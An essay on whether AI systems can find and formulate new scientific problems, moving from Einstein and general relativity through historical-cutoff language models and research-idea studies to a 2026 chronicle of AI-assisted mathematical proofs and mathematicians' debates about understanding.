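In the 1880s, most physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley chose to work on a known question, how fast the Earth moves through the ether. They couldn't measure that speed directly, so they asked instead whether one half of a split beam of light would arrive late if the two halves were sent along perpendicular paths and recombined. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes their equipment, which stood on a stone slab floating in mercury. They did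 not find the delay they expected.

Noticing that something needs explaining is harder to spot, because the fact in question may look perfectly ordinary. Mass plays two roles in Newton's physics. A body's inertial mass, mᵢ, determines how strongly it resists a push, and its gravitational mass, m_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore accelerates at

a = (m_g / mᵢ) × g

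where g is the strength of gravity at that place. All bodies fall alike only if the two masses are always equal. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, recounts that Newton confirmed this to one part in a thousand, Laplace to one in ten million and Eötvös to one in a billion. Newton's theory gives no reason for it. Most physicists were content to measure the coincidence more precisely, while Einstein thought it needed an explanation.

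Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein responded differently to Michelson and Morley's result. Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the delay. (The Earth's diameter would shrink by about six centimetres.) In 1905 Einstein reformulated the problem by dropping the ether and the assumption that everyone shares a single time. Henri Poincaré had treated one variable in the equations as a "fictitious time", and Einstein took it to be time itself.

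Lorentz's theory, in its final form, made the same predictions as Einstein's for experiments like this one. A verifier that checked only predictions could not have distinguished them. This is a serious problem for training or testing a system on replacing the terms of a question. Zhang reports that the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan would judge AI systems' theories partly by how simple they are and how much they explain.

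Collins, a sociologist of science, doubts that AI could formulate problems at all. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that scientists rely on belonging to a community that can invent words for problems nobody foresaw. Computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, but someone first has to decide what counts as data, as with BACON. Language models can invent notation, since GPT-6 Astra made up a shorthand for each ARC-AGI-3 game. But the shorthand recorded things the game already displayed, and no one else had to accept it, whereas Einstein had to persuade other physicists to change what they meant by "time". Collins gives a good reason to expect that AI systems would have difficulty with this, though the difficulty depends on people's willingness to listen as well as on what the systems can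 think of.

### Art students and a table of objects

Psychologists began to study problem finding as a separate skill in the 1960s. Jacob Getzels distinguished "presented" problems, which are given to you already stated, from "discovered" problems, which you have to find first. He and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi then studied this difference in 31 students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago and reported the results in *The Creative Vision* (1976).

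Each of the 31 students, all men, came into a studio with 27 objects on one table and a second, empty table. The researchers asked him to choose some objects, arrange them as he liked on the empty table and draw them. They recorded how many objects he handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. Some students quickly picked a few objects and started drawing. Others handled many, rearranged them and changed their minds after they had begun to draw. Art experts who didn't know how the students had worked then rated the drawings.

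The students who explored more before drawing tended to produce drawings that the experts considered more original, with a correlation of roughly 0.5. Exploration was much more weakly correlated with craftsmanship. It also correlated at about 0.3 with the students' success as artists seven years later.

With only 31 people, a correlation of 0.3 is compatible with anything from no relationship to one of about 0.6. The keenest students may have explored more and also worked harder in later life, so problem finding may not have caused their success. The study's design is probably more useful now than its numbers, because it measured how people arrived at a problem separately from how well they carried out the work. Hardly any test of AI does this. ARC Prize came close in May 2026, when its staff reviewed failed games and noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to commit early to a wrong theory of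 the game.

### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity to argue that language models cannot formulate a new theory. He starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished and illustrated with beans. If you know that every bean in a bag is white and that a handful came from the bag, you can deduce that the handful is white. If you draw many beans from a bag and all are white, you can infer by induction that the rest are white too. If you find white beans on a table next to a bag of white beans, you may guess that they came from the bag. Peirce called this guess at an explanation abduction.

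Zahavy argues that AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction. He says general relativity required abduction, because there was too little evidence to infer it from data and nobody can deduce a theory's axioms, since deduction starts from them. Language models have no mechanism for this kind of abduction, so he concludes that a model with everything Einstein knew would not have invented the theory.

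In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would not feel any gravity on the way down. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When she lets go of some objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. From inside the box, she can't tell this from gravity. Einstein proposed that acceleration and gravity are physically equivalent, an idea known as the equivalence principle. It implies that inertial and gravitational mass should be equal. Zahavy calls Einstein's process "manipulative abduction", which means forming hypotheses by acting on something, here an imagined physical situation.

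Zahavy's first premise has held up well on deduction. He granted in January 2026 that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and models have since proved long-open conjectures. His claim about induction is less secure. He himself cites work in which neural networks failed to recover the rules of arithmetic, and the study of planetary orbits in which a network predicted positions without finding Newton's law. Induction means inferring general rules from cases, and a system with those failures has not mastered it.

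The second premise depends on what counts as data. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and its one known failure concerned Mercury. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicts, a discrepancy that takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree. Astronomers explained it with an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce and would also have added a planet.

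That is convincing for a system that only fits observations, but Einstein had other reasons to look for a new theory. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, whereas special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such contradictions in the scientific literature, much as it finds a bug in a program. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also very precise data. It didn't show up as an error because a theory can predict perfectly and still leave a coincidence unexplained. So the evidence for a new theory was not as scarce as Zahavy suggests, though someone had to notice that the equality was evidence.

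Zahavy writes that without a gap between prediction and observation there is "no gradient" to push a system towards a new theory. This describes training rather than use. A trained model working through a physics problem can investigate a contradiction that has no effect on any loss, and it does so without adjusting its parameters to fit Newton's data.

Zahavy considers the reply that Einstein was compressing after all, because he looked for one short theory to cover both inertia and gravity. He answers that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity, and ended up with ten complicated equations that had no clear geometric meaning. Correcting this took two more years. This history is a problem for a system that requires a simpler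 theory at every step, but not for one that can accept a complicated theory for a while when searching for a simpler one, just as a chess program can give up a piece to win the game.

### Is the limit structural?

Zahavy's third premise is the most ambitious. He calls language models "structurally incapable" of the leap because they handle words about the physical world without any experience of it. If the limit is structural, neither more scale nor better training could ever help while the models remained the same kind of system. The weaker claim, that they have not made such a leap yet, would allow that either might be enough.

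Language models can do some abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy thinks they can do the ordinary kind, which is picking the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced a test of whether models can infer a hidden hypothesis that explains the behaviour they observe and, judging by its title, found that they do this poorly.

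Zahavy also accepts that the ARC-AGI grid puzzles require an abductive leap, since they have too few examples for statistics and no instructions to deduce anything from. But he thinks they leave out learning by manipulating something. ARC-AGI-3, which came out two months after his paper, includes much of that, and GPT-6 Astra eventually learned its games as efficiently as people. However, the games use familiar ideas such as containers and paint, so Astra never had to invent an explanation unlike anything in its training text.

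This leaves the narrower claim that models can't invent a cause for which language has no precedent. That is difficult to test, because most of general relativity's parts seem to have had precedents. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and lifts, falling bodies and acceleration all had names. If Einstein's achievement was to combine these in a way nobody else had thought of, then the combination was extraordinary but its parts were not new. Zahavy would need to say which idea could not have come from combining existing ones.

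His evidence that the leap needs a body comes mainly from Einstein's own account, including a remark that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. People are often wrong about how they think. Even if Einstein was right about himself, his account only tells us how one person found the theory, and there might be other ways to find it. The conclusion Einstein drew from the box can also be put in words. Since the two masses are always equal, no experiment with falling objects can distinguish gravity from acceleration. This short inference doesn't seem to require a feeling of weight, but nobody can show that a mind without such feelings would have tried to make it.

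Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulations that they can act in. He contrasts Google's video generator Veo, which shows an apple falling because unsupported things usually fall in videos, with Genie, which lets a user or an agent intervene in the scene it generates. An agent could, for example, cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens. Such simulations might well help, and agents built on language models can already write and run physics simulations in code. But if a simulation in code is enough, then bodily experience is not what these systems lack, and the limit looks much less structural. Zahavy restricts the proposal to the physical sciences and expects mathematics to need a different kind of simulation, so success in mathematics would not refute him.

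### A model that has read nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a direct test, in which developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He regards this as a test of artificial general intelligence and proposed it at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang's summary of a report in *Nature*.

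The cutoff year matters a lot. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so a model that had read the German physics journals up to 1911 would already have the idea that Zahavy considers the leap. It would still have to think of gravity as the curvature of space and time, which Einstein did in 1912, and find the right equations. That would be a remarkable result, but testing whether a model can come up with something like the equivalence principle would require text that stops in 1906.

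Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model he trained only on text from before 1900. According to Zhang, he wanted it to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described phenomena that physicists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in quanta, but it did not develop the idea. It mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

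Even the remark about pulses is weaker evidence than it looks. Newton thought light was made of particles, and many pre-1900 books discuss his view. Hla also knew what the right answer would look like, so he could pick out a lucky phrase that a physicist in 1899 would have passed over. And he chose which phenomena to show the model, so even if it had explained them, he would have been the one who noticed that they needed explaining.

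In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a bigger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They mention Hassabis's question but do not report a test of it. Talkie would be unsuitable for that test because general relativity was 15 years old by the end of 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions instead, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for the photocopying process.

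Their first results are modest. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also showed talkie a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others. It solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, they gave it a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That step is very small, but it suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation.

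### Text from the future

A historical model is useful only if its training text contains nothing from after its cutoff date, which is difficult to ensure. Libraries misdate documents, and modern editors sometimes add introductions or footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove anachronistic documents, but talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws from his New Deal. It also had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Zhang reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

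Later training can also introduce modern influences. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists, like a web article.

Leakage casts doubt on a model's successes but not on its failures. If a model whose training data included a few stray modern footnotes discovered general relativity, we could not rule out that it had read about the theory. If the same model failed, the leak would not matter, because it would have failed even with extra help.

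In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, and ask present-day models to reconstruct the solutions. This is far cheaper than training a historical model, and it allows researchers to test the best models available. But a model may still recognise a famous discovery, and whoever writes the puzzle has already formulated the problem. The test is therefore better evidence of whether a model can solve a well-posed problem than of whether it can find one.

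### What failure would prove

These failures say very little about what scale can do, because the models are small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so talkie took about

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 15 times as many, and its training data also included plenty of modern physics. It still couldn't solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, so there is no reason to expect a smaller model to discover general relativity.

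The poor quality of the text makes this worse. Software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes with old print. As a result, for the same amount of computation, Levine and colleagues got only 30% as much from training on its output as from training on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model at the level of the original ChatGPT. Only part of that would be from before 1911, which may not be enough to train a model like today's best, so Hassabis's test may have to wait until developers can get much more out of each page.

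A fairer experiment would include a control, such as the "modern twin" of the historical model talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on web text with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, partly because many test questions were about things after 1930, but the two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic. If the twin can't solve hard physics problems whose principles are in its training text, then a historical model's failure to find new principles shows only that both models are weak.

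Almost no one would pass the test either. Around a thousand physicists who could read the same journals as Einstein held academic posts at the start of the twentieth century. Einstein took eight years, needed Grossmann to teach him the mathematics, and published wrong equations on the way. David Hilbert came close to the final equations in 1915, but he had learned of the problem from Einstein. Suppose one physicist in a thousand would have succeeded, and a model is equally likely to be as good as a typical physicist or to have no chance at all. If the model fails, the probability that it is as good as a physicist falls only from 50% to 49.97%, whereas a success would be overwhelming evidence that it is.

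A model has one advantage over Einstein in that researchers can run it thousands of times. A program could also partially verify each theory the model proposed by checking whether it produces Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century. But the program would also accept a theory that added a planet Vulcan with the right mass and orbit, so someone would have to build in a preference for theories that produce the number without adjusting anything to fit. All of this assumes that the model is already looking for a new theory of gravity.

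### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Most research questions are less ambitious than Einstein's, and experiments on them can use existing models. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University compared research ideas from 49 specialists in language technology with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The specialists and the system worked on the same seven topics and filled in the same template, and a language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. Seventy-nine specialists rated the proposals without knowing where they came from.

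Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at an average of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. The AI's ideas seemed slightly less feasible, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the human participants had thought of their idea on the spot and did not consider it one of their best, so the study did not compare the AI with experts at their best. The AI also repeated itself often, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were really different from one another.

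In a 2025 follow-up study, 43 specialists each received one of the ideas at random, spent over 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. New reviewers judged the papers, again without knowing whether a person or an AI had thought of the idea. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures.

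One likely reason is that reviewers could see problems in a finished paper that they hadn't seen in a proposal, such as a missing comparison or a method that didn't work. An idea may sound novel because nobody has tried it, and nobody may have tried it because specialists know it won't work. It may also not be new. In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents closely followed or borrowed heavily from existing work.

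These results come from models that are now at least two years old, and they concern a narrow kind of research. They also cover only part of problem formulation, because Si and his colleagues chose the topics. The system had to propose a method for, say, making models more factual, but didn't have to decide whether factuality was worth working on.

In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI had its system AI Scientist-v2 come up with its own hypotheses, run the experiments and write papers within the theme of a machine-learning workshop. Sakana's staff picked three papers to submit, with the organisers' agreement. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The paper found that a training technique meant to help networks combine what they had learned did not work. Whether the technique works is a respectable question for a workshop, but people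 had set the theme and chosen the best papers, and the other two still fell short of acceptance. Zahavy regards an earlier version of the system as a recombiner of existing ideas, which seems fair, though many workshop papers by people also recombine existing ideas.

METR came closer to asking models to choose their own questions when it asked them to design tests, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a general lack of ability is a less likely explanation. They may never have learned from reinforcement learning what makes a test worth running. They may also have lacked information that METR's staff have, such as which tests the staff have already tried and which questions keep coming up in their work. Much of this has probably never been written down, and a new employee might do badly in the first week for the same reason.

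## Mathematics in 2026 as a test case

A proof is much easier to judge than a design for a new test. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of rules. Repeated sampling works especially well with a verifier this strict.

Lean doesn't help mathematicians decide what to prove. Its kernel checks that 3,471 × 29 = 100,659 in the same way as it checks a theorem that mathematicians have wanted to prove for a century. It doesn't help them choose good definitions either. For example, mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime number because leaving it out makes the rest of arithmetic simpler. If 1 were prime, 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes would need an exception. Lean would accept proofs based on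 either definition.

It is easier in mathematics than in most subjects to see which part of the work an AI system has done. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions with high scores, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. The mathematicians chose the problems, so the results are evidence of how well AlphaEvolve searches for solutions but not of whether it can formulate problems.

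Lean also checks only what someone has written in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper on a result about fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September. The Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying written proof. The theorem can still be true in such a case, but the Lean check is no evidence for the written argument.

### The record from May to November

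In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has nearly 2*n* such pairs, and a suitably scaled grid has slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

An OpenAI model disproved this, and *LLMs and Napkin Problems* (Mitra, 2026) dates the announcement to 20 May. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Hacker News' *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, says that for some fixed δ there are infinitely many values of *n* with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, n^0.014, doesn't reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10^21, so nobody could have found the construction by drawing points and counting.

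People had posed the problem, but Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. Encouraged, Mitra tried the public model GPT-5.5 on open problems from his old papers on network algorithms, but it could not solve them. He was using a different model, but his experience is a reminder that the famous successes are a selection from a larger number of attempts.

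In July the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial calculation can be reversed. Schneier (2026) notes in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that the counterexample was quick to check, and that the AI seems to have found it by combining learned intuition with extensive search. In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

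Credit became harder to assign in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster showed that several equations for fluid flow can break down into infinities when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) wrote that they had extended a strategy from two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. AI had contributed significantly to the arguments, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking them. OpenAI then announced its own result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a million-dollar Millennium Prize Problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours were already circulating about the proof's origin, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

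On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. The press cites these two numbers most often, and both are right, since one is the number of papers and the other the number of problems. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, also gives 722 papers. Torres cites 377 results, and revisions to the release might explain the difference from 372.

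OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples, and 42% came with full Lean certificates. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

For most of these results, people only chose the problem and wrote a single prompt. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model failed on about nine problems in ten. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent $1,100 to $11,000 per solved problem, which is still less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

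Twelve days later an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) says that a Lean version of the proof followed the next day and that the company published both on 26 October. The theorem implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the 6 October release had included proofs of the Kakeya conjecture in only two settings.

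Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to *n* differs from its expected value by at most about √n, ignoring factors that grow slowly. For n = 10^24, that is an error of at most about 10^12 in roughly 1.8 × 10^22 primes, or one prime in 18 billion. One of OpenAI's October results had established a weaker limit of about n^(7/8), which allows an error of about 5% at n = 10^24. That result did not come from the standard three-hour procedure.

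Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and he steered Claude through repeated attempts. He published the proof only as Lean code, because a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Several independently written checkers accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, declared "full confidence" in it the next day.

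Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have solved the problem alone. Alpöge's contribution was clearly large, but he probably could not have solved it alone either. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, in areas of number theory where he says he has little mastery.

### Are models mainly good at counterexamples?

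In August the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all the most famous results by language models were counterexamples. He doubted that this could be explained just by a system's ability to keep guessing until it finds the one object needed to refute a general claim. His reason was that it is surprisingly hard to say which results are counterexamples.

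He takes a theorem of Ivan Vinogradov's about sums of three primes, such as 21 = 3 + 7 + 11. Written out in full, it reads:

Every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

(Gowers leaves out the word "odd". Including even numbers would require a version of Goldbach's conjecture, but this doesn't affect his argument.) The opposite claim is that for every *N*, some odd number at or above *N* is not the sum of three primes. Vinogradov refuted that claim by showing that a suitable *N* exists. Logically, his *N* is a counterexample, but no mathematician would call it one, because his work went into showing that an arbitrary large *n* is the sum of three primes, and the value of *N* was incidental.

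Gowers compares this with a 1981 result by Gluskin about how different two geometrical spaces can be. There is a positive constant *c* such that, for every dimension *n*, there are two *n*-dimensional spaces at least *cn* apart. This statement has the same logical pattern as Vinogradov's theorem, but everyone would call Gluskin's spaces an example. It is easy to give the spaces the right dimension, and the whole difficulty is getting them far enough apart.

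Whether an example is also a counterexample depends on what people expected. One of OpenAI's August results concerned colouring the lines between points so that no triangle has a single colour. Two colours are enough for five points, if you colour the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue, but not for six. Replacing each of the five points with another pentagon in two new colours gives 25 points with four colours, and repeating this gives 5^(k/2) points with *k* colours. OpenAI's model proved that the largest possible number of points eventually exceeds c^k for every fixed *c*. This was a counterexample to what many people had expected, but Gowers had weakly expected it and had once looked for such a construction himself, so he saw it as an example.

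He concluded that models probably have no special talent for counterexamples. They know a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts, which helps with some ways of finding examples, such as trying the standard ones in turn or picking an object at random and showing that it probably works. Other ways require what he calls a "nose", the ability to sense that an approach is making progress. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are ten options at each step, there are 10^20 paths to explore. A mathematician who can reliably discard eight of the ten options each time has only about a million.

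In August, Gowers thought that models did not yet have this ability to the same degree as people. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without progress. He saw two reasons why scale might not fix this easily. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so a model can't learn from them which approaches mathematicians abandoned. A model that can run a huge search also has less need to learn to prune it. But he expected models to keep improving quickly and made no claim about what they would never do.

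The pattern he had noticed did not last long.

| 2026 | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture false | Counterexample |
| July | Jacobian conjecture false | Counterexample |
| August | A non-sofic group, long sought in group theory | Example |
| August | Faster growth in the colouring problem | Example |
| October | First limit of the form n^(7/8) on the error in counting primes | Theorem |
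| October | Unique Games Conjecture, on problems that are hard to solve even approximately | Theorem |
| October | Local smoothing conjecture | Theorem |
| November | Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force | Example |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Theorem |
| November | VP ≠ VNP | Theorem |

The last of these is especially hard to explain as a lucky guess. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both combine the same products, but the determinant subtracts some of them while the permanent adds them all. Shortcuts can compute the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. The conjecture, from the 1970s, is that no such shortcut exists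 for the permanent.

Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs on 23 November, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must be at least about

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant *c*. The exponent on the right keeps growing with *n*, so the number eventually exceeds any fixed power. A proof like this has to rule out every possible short method at once. There are infinitely many of them, so no amount of trying them one at a time would have been enough.

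Gowers had written that models' strongest theorems were mostly not on the level of their strongest counterexamples, but that is no longer true. About four in five results in the October release were not counterexamples, and the Riemann hypothesis is more famous than anything models had refuted. Its proof also weakens the suspicion that AI succeeds only on famous problems that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign.

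His explanation has held up better than the pattern it was meant to explain. A system with wide knowledge and many attempts can find theorems as well as examples, and a 250,000-page argument is roughly what one might expect from a system with little need to prune. Gowers had said he would be confident that models had gone beyond this if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem asks how many points one can choose in an *n*-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, without three of them lying in a line. The solution cut the best known upper limit from slightly below 3^n to about 2.756^n, using a method quite unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians immediately began using it.

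### Did the Riemann proof contain a new idea?

The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose you want to show that an equation has few solutions. You construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and arrange for each zero to count several times over. For example, (*x* − 2)³ is zero only at *x* = 2, but that zero counts three times, so it has a "multiplicity" of 3. A polynomial of degree *D* can't have more than *D* zeros counted in this way. If every solution is a zero of multiplicity *m*, then

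number of solutions ≤ D / m

With a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 20, the equation has at most 50 solutions.

Mathematicians usually detect multiplicity by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each further lift in the chain partly substitutes for extra multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts if *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

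It is not entirely clear whose idea the chain was. Maier says that Alpöge credits it to Claude. Alpöge writes in his own note that ideas from a simpler problem "led us" to examine such chains, and he specifically credits Claude with the length. He had brought Claude to the simpler problem, and he had also recognised that an OpenAI model's argument, published in the company's October release, was Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. Claude then helped turn that argument into something much stronger.

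Most specialists who have commented emphasise how much known mathematics the proof contains. Tao (2026) thought, after a very early look, that the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a vast network of links between number theory and symmetry (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Marcus says that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics.

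A proof built from known ingredients can still contain a new idea. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both decades old. The new step was to see that a chain of lifts could play the part of multiplicity in a setting that seemed to have none. This is a demanding kind of concept recognition, similar to seeing that *a* corresponds to *z* in Hofstadter's letter puzzle. If Alpöge's account is right, he and Claude had a new idea, and Claude contributed substantially to it. How important the idea is will depend on how people simplify the proof. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments soon, and if those don't need the chain, it may turn out to have been an unnecessary complication.

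The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a reason not to assume that a strange proof is a deep one. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, told her husband that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information so that a quick test can detect errors. This code was new to her, which is some evidence against the view that models only recombine what they have read. But she thought there might also be a proof using a more natural code that mathematicians already knew.

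### Theorems and understanding

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) argues that people who measure mathematics by its theorems misunderstand it. He quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis gives the example of Theorem 0.5, from one of his own unpublished papers. Once he had thought of the theorem, he could easily write down the exact statement, and he knew that it was true and that the proof would be straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to exist and finding definitions that made it simple to express. Other mathematicians later adopted those definitions, which also appeared in a 700-page book.

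Bessis made his reputation by using one of the same definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. He calls the man who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the better mathematician who wrote the definition. This is only one case, and he says that research isn't always like this. Many proofs are hard however good the definitions are. But he identifies a real gap in the evidence from 2026, since nearly all the celebrated results answered questions people had already stated. If he is right, models could keep proving famous conjectures while mathematicians' understanding hardly improves, and few of the definitions mathematicians adopt in the coming years will come from models.

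On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that took this worry further. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the text. The medallists accept that models can solve major problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and fear that mass-producing answers could destroy fertile ground. In the past, mathematicians usually solved a famous problem only after finding a new method, which students and colleagues then spent years simplifying and applying elsewhere, but a model can supply the answer without that process.

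A week earlier, Tao (2026) had given the example of whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The answer has little direct practical importance because engineers already know well enough how to simulate fluids. Mathematicians valued the question mainly for the methods they hoped to develop by working on it. An AI solution that nobody could learn from would answer the question but ruin it as a source of further progress.

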